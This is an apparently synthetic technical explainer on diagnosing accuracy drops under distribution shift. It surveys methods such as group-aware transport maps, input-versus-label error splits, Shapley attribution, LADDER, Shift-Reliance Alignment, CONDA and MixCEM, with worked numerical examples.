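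Transport maps, which describe a shift as a rule for moving points of one set towards the other, can also give strange explanations. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a k-cluster map to explain how low earners differ from high earners in part of the 1994 census data. The map closed 87% of the distance between the groups, but it did this partly by turning a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. It changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low earners. Among women alone, it closed only 73.6% of the distance.

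Such a map isn't strictly false as a description of two populations, but it is useless to a policymaker looking for ways to raise incomes. It could also make a reader think that high earners are more often women, when the opposite is true.

Stein and colleagues' remedy is to choose the map that does best for the group it serves worst:

maximise over maps T: min over groups g of PercentExplained_g(T)

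With men and women as the groups, the new map changed age and education instead of sex. It closed 86.6% of the distance overall and 81.8% among women. The two maps fit almost equally well overall, so overall fit gave little reason to prefer either explanation. Kulinski and Inouye point out that many different maps can explain a shift unless assumptions are made about its type.

The original maps could also be unstable. In one test, a small change to the low earners' data turned an explanation based on age into one that also switched women to men. The share of people whose sex the map left unchanged fell from 76.7% to 65.0%.

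For images, Stein and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs of mammals into captions and mapped the word counts. The ordinary map turned a cluster of mostly antelopes into porcupines by deleting "horns" twice and adding "spiky" twice. The group-aware map turned them into horses, which are hoofed like antelopes. It still fit poorly, explaining 12.3% of the difference overall, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary map. The two groups were hoofed animals and rodents, and for the worse-off group the figure rose only from −16.6% to −4.7%. A negative value means that the map moved the group further from its target. The method also requires someone to name the groups in advance, so it does not protect groups that are left out.

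## Does a named shift explain a fall in accuracy?

Suppose a classifier does much worse on new photographs than on old ones, and a comparison of concept scores ranks "indoors" first among the changes. This ranking describes how the images changed, but it doesn't show why accuracy fell, because the classifier may hardly use that concept. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?* that many shifts have no effect on a given model and some even improve its performance. Explaining the fall also requires knowing how the model responds to the change.

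### An exact answer for average logits

For a bottleneck with a linear final layer, part of this question has an exact answer. The logit of a class is b + Σ_i w_i c_i, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If concept i has an average score of m_i on the old images and m_i′ on the new ones, then

change in average logit = Σ_i w_i (m_i′ − m_i).

Suppose the average score for "indoors" rises by 0.018. If the concept's weight for the class "chair" is 10, the rise adds 0.18 to the average chair logit, which can be calculated without labels. If the weight is 0, a rise of any size adds nothing.

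The same sum doesn't work for accuracy, which depends on which logit is largest for each image. If "indoors" has a weight of 10 for every class, an increase in "indoors" raises all the logits equally and changes no predictions. Comparing two classes avoids that problem, but averages still don't show what happens to individual images. For example, if the truck logit exceeds the ship logit by 1 in each of four truck photographs, the model gets all four right. If the differences in a new set of four trucks are 5, 5, −1 and −1, the average difference has doubled to 2, even though the model now gets only half of them right. Accuracy can also fall sharply with no change in any average, as in the earlier example where cows moved off the grass and other grass scenes took their place.

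The sum describes changes in the model's scores, which may not reflect changes in what the images show. If a brighter camera raises every "indoors" score by 0.018, the contribution is still 0.18, even though no more photographs show rooms. The breakdown is equally exact for a bottleneck built on random strings. If the images stay the same while their correct labels change, every term is zero, no matter how far accuracy falls.

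### Changed inputs or changed labels

Explaining a fall in accuracy requires knowing where the model makes mistakes, which normally takes labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a rise in error into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. The method requires enough labelled new data to measure the error, but less than training a new model would require.

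Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's expected error on input x in the old and new data. We can compare them only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, with density proportional to p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the old and new input densities. S gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets.

In an invented example, the share of indoor photographs rises from 20% to 80%. The error stays at 10% on outdoor photographs and rises from 30% to 40% on indoor ones, so the overall error rises from 14% to 34%. S is half indoor and half outdoor, and the 20-point rise splits as follows.

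| Cause | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar inputs that are hard | E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old] | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Changed relation between inputs and labels | E_S[R_new] − E_S[R_old] | 25 − 20 = 5 |
| Inputs that were rare or absent before | E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new] | 34 − 25 = 9 |

Cai and colleagues estimate these terms by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When the two sets are the same size, they weight each old example by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example by the probability that it is old.

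Changed inputs account for 15 of the 20 points here, but that figure depends on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard two-way split, which first applies the old error rates to the new inputs. That raises the error here from 14% to 26%, so the split attributes 12 points to the inputs and 8 to the relation.

The split can still point to a useful remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The split attributed a substantial part of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under. The split attributed most of the fall to unfamiliar inputs, and training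 on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The method also works with a summary of the input, which could be the concept scores. The middle term would then include everything the scores leave out. For example, rotated chairs might get the same concept scores as upright ones but cause more mistakes. The split would show this as a change in the relation between concepts and labels, even though "chair" still means the same thing.

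Removing a shift doesn't necessarily restore accuracy either. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image network that had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with a network trained the ordinary way, it lost less accuracy to shifts in the features but much more to changes in the relation between features and labels. Overall, it was no more accurate on the new images.

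### Dividing the blame among several causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues allow for more than two causes. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Each variable's dependence on its direct causes is a mechanism that may have changed. They reweight old examples to estimate how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed. They then use the Shapley value from game theory to score each mechanism by the change in performance it adds, averaged over every order in which the mechanisms could change.

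In the example above, changing the inputs first adds 12 points of error, and then changing the relation adds 8. In the other order, the relation adds 2 and the inputs add 18. The Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 15 points for the inputs and 5 for the relation. A mechanism that changes without affecting performance gets a value of zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, with some of the older patients removed to create a known shift, and tested it on data from hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance to the difference in age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%.

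The method gives less specific answers for images. For tumour detection in tissue samples from five hospitals, it treated the whole image as one variable. It attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in the labels, but couldn't identify the visual difference responsible. Putting concepts into the graph would require knowing how "indoors", "cluttered" and "chair" influence one another, which generally can't be determined from data alone. The method also requires labelled examples from both datasets and observations of every variable in the graph.

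### Finding the groups that fail

Another approach starts from the mistakes and looks for what the affected images have in common. *Domino* (2022) grouped images using joint image-text embeddings together with the model's errors, and described the groups in words. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, build on the aligner of Moayeri and colleagues. For images of one class, their method works as follows:

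1. Map the classifier's features into the space of an image-text model such as CLIP.
2. Subtract the average vector of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. Find the captions or sentences from medical reports that best match this difference.
4. Have a language model read them and propose attributes that the classifier may depend on.
5. Score the images for each attribute, and check whether those with low scores have a much higher error rate.

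Using the method on chest x-rays, Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with chest tubes and 31% in those without. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier was best at finding patients who were already being treated. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports a performance of 60.3% for patients without tubes, perhaps because the patients were sorted differently. Retraining the final layer on balanced data raised the 60.3% to 76.2%.

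The language model can also read the technical information stored with an image. This revealed a 10% accuracy gap between mammograms that encode brightness in two different ways. An ordinary caption would be unlikely to mention the encoding.

LADDER needs class labels for the images it analyses, to identify wrong predictions. It doesn't need attribute labels, but it depends on good captions and on the image-text model. It looks for failures within one dataset, while *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups on which the model's performance falls sharply between two datasets, then searches for the variables responsible. The user chooses in advance how large a subgroup and a shift must be to matter.

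A group that the classifier handles poorly can help explain a fall in accuracy if its share of patients grows. Taking the detection rates of 98% with tubes and 31% without at face value, suppose the share of patients with tubes drops from 80% to 40%. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the overall detection rate falls by 0.67 × 40, or about 27 points. But patients with tubes may also have larger collapses that are easier to see. Erasing the tubes from the x-rays and running the classifier again would show how much it depends on the tubes themselves.

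### Editing one cue at a time

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, published in October 2026, use edits of this kind to choose between models that answer questions about images. They predict each model's error on new data as

error on old data + Σ_j (reliance on cue j × share of new questions on which cue j misleads).

To measure how much a model relies on a cue such as the surrounding scene, Mohammad and Younis erase a television from an image of a living room and ask the model whether there is a television. They then ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Reliance is the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second, so errors caused by the editing should largely cancel. They use 100 labelled images from the old data.

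The product has the same form as the weight times the change in average score, but its first factor measures the effect on errors. Suppose model A has an error rate of 5% on old data and a reliance of 0.40, and model B has 8% and 0.05. If the scene misleads on 2% of new questions, the predicted error rates are 5.8% for A and 8.1% for B. If it misleads on 80%, they are 37% and 12%, so B is the better choice.

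A separate detector estimates how often a cue misleads. If it flags a share q of the new questions, the corrected estimate is

(q − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Measuring these two rates takes 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new domain, but the candidate models never have to run there.

In 29 of 87 test sets, the method chose a different model from the one with the lowest error on the old data, and its choice was better in 27 of those 29. In preregistered tests, the scene suggested the wrong answer on about 80% of questions. On new images from two collections, the method reduced the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On COCO, it made no clear difference (6.4% compared with 6.6%), contrary to the prediction. Nearly every candidate model already answered COCO's misleading questions correctly, so the scene caused few errors there.

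The score is better at ranking models than at predicting their error. On COCO, its error estimates were several times too high. It also assumes that the effects of different cues are additive. Choosing the model with the fewest mistakes on 650 labelled questions drawn directly from the test distribution worked better than the score on COCO and nearly as well on the other two collections. The advantage of Mohammad and Younis's method is that one set of labels can be reused for many test sets with different mixtures of questions.

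The methods differ in what they need from the new data.

| Method | Labels from the new data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes in average logit | None | A linear final layer |
| Split into inputs and relation | Enough to measure the error | A classifier that separates old from new inputs |
| Shapley attribution | Labelled examples | A known causal graph |
| LADDER | Class labels, if the failures are in the new data | Captions or reports |
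| Shift-Reliance Alignment | 650 to 1,200 to calibrate a detector | Edited images from the old data |

### Bottlenecks that adapt to new data

A bottleneck can also lose accuracy under a shift, sometimes more than a classifier without concepts. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two types of shift. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged. A concept-level shift, such as a change from water to land behind a bird, changes that distribution but should not change the distribution of predictions. The paper calls a concept set complete if, under both types of shift, some classifier working from the scores gives the same distribution of predictions on old and new data.

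The first definition describes an ideal, because corruption tests by Zhang, Prasse and colleagues showed that noise and blur change concept scores. Choi and colleagues recognise this when they list unstable concept scores as one way a bottleneck can fail. The definition of completeness is too weak. If a classifier calls every image a landbird, its predictions are identical on both datasets, so every concept set passes. A useful definition would also require accurate predictions.

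Their method, CONDA, adapts a bottleneck using unlabelled new images. It also needs the averages and covariances of the old concept scores for each class, but not the old images. For each new image, it takes a provisional label from either zero-shot classification or a linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then makes three changes:

1. It adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores for each class resemble that class's old scores.
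2. It retrains the final layer on the provisional labels.
3. It adds new concept vectors with their own linear layer, to cover concepts missing from the original set.

The table shows average accuracy per class on shifted data, in per cent. For the bottlenecks, it shows accuracy before and after adaptation. The last column is for a bottleneck that learns unnamed concept vectors.

| Shifted data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned concepts |
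|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| MetaShift (contexts) | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

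The largest gain, 28.7 points for post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is less impressive given that guessing between the task's two classes would get 50% and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was already 61.1%. The provisional labels seem to limit the method. In all three cases where adaptation reduced accuracy, the original bottleneck was more accurate than both classifiers that supplied the labels.

Adjusting the concept vectors helped most with corrupted images. It had little effect when backgrounds changed, and retraining the final layer alone sometimes matched or beat the full method. The adjustment can also hide the shift. If waterbirds now appear on land, their scores for "water" should fall, but the method pushes the scores back towards their old values. The original concept vectors are therefore better for describing the change.

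The Camelyon17 results also show that a visible shift needn't reduce accuracy. Choi and colleagues' linear probe was slightly more accurate on tissue from the new hospital (93.7%) than on the old data (92.1%). Zhang, Singh and colleagues had found that accuracy fell between hospitals in the same collection, but they used a small encoder trained on everyday photographs. Choi and colleagues used one trained on medical images, which may explain much of the difference.

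### When correcting concepts stops helping

If a shift damages the concept scores, a user could correct them by hand. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) reports that these corrections often fail in models where information can bypass the named concepts. These include post-hoc CBM with its residual, and concept embedding models, whose concept vectors depend on the image.

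After a user has corrected every concept, an ordinary bottleneck predicts f(c), where c contains only the true concept values, so noisy and clean versions of a photograph get the same prediction. A model with a bypass predicts f(c, r(x)), where r(x) is the extra information from the image. If noise pushes r(x) outside the range seen in training, it can make the prediction wrong even when every concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

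Removing the bypass would cost accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, as the earlier bird test with 22 concepts showed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead propose MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

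H is 1 when p is 0.5, so the model drops the image-dependent part when it is unsure. At p = 0.9, the model keeps about 53% of that part. This helps only if the model becomes less certain on unfamiliar images. If it is confidently wrong, it still uses the harmful information.

On clean bird photographs with only a quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was 74.5%, about the same as the concept embedding model's (74.4%) and well above the ordinary bottleneck's (56.5%). With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% before corrections, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Correcting concepts then improved MixCEM's accuracy considerably more than the concept embedding model's. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48%.

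MixCEM did less well on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where the concept labels came from CLIP. After corrections, it was less accurate than a classifier that used only the corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to errors in CLIP's labels. They also point out that an expert can't correct a concept if the shift has made it unrecognisable.
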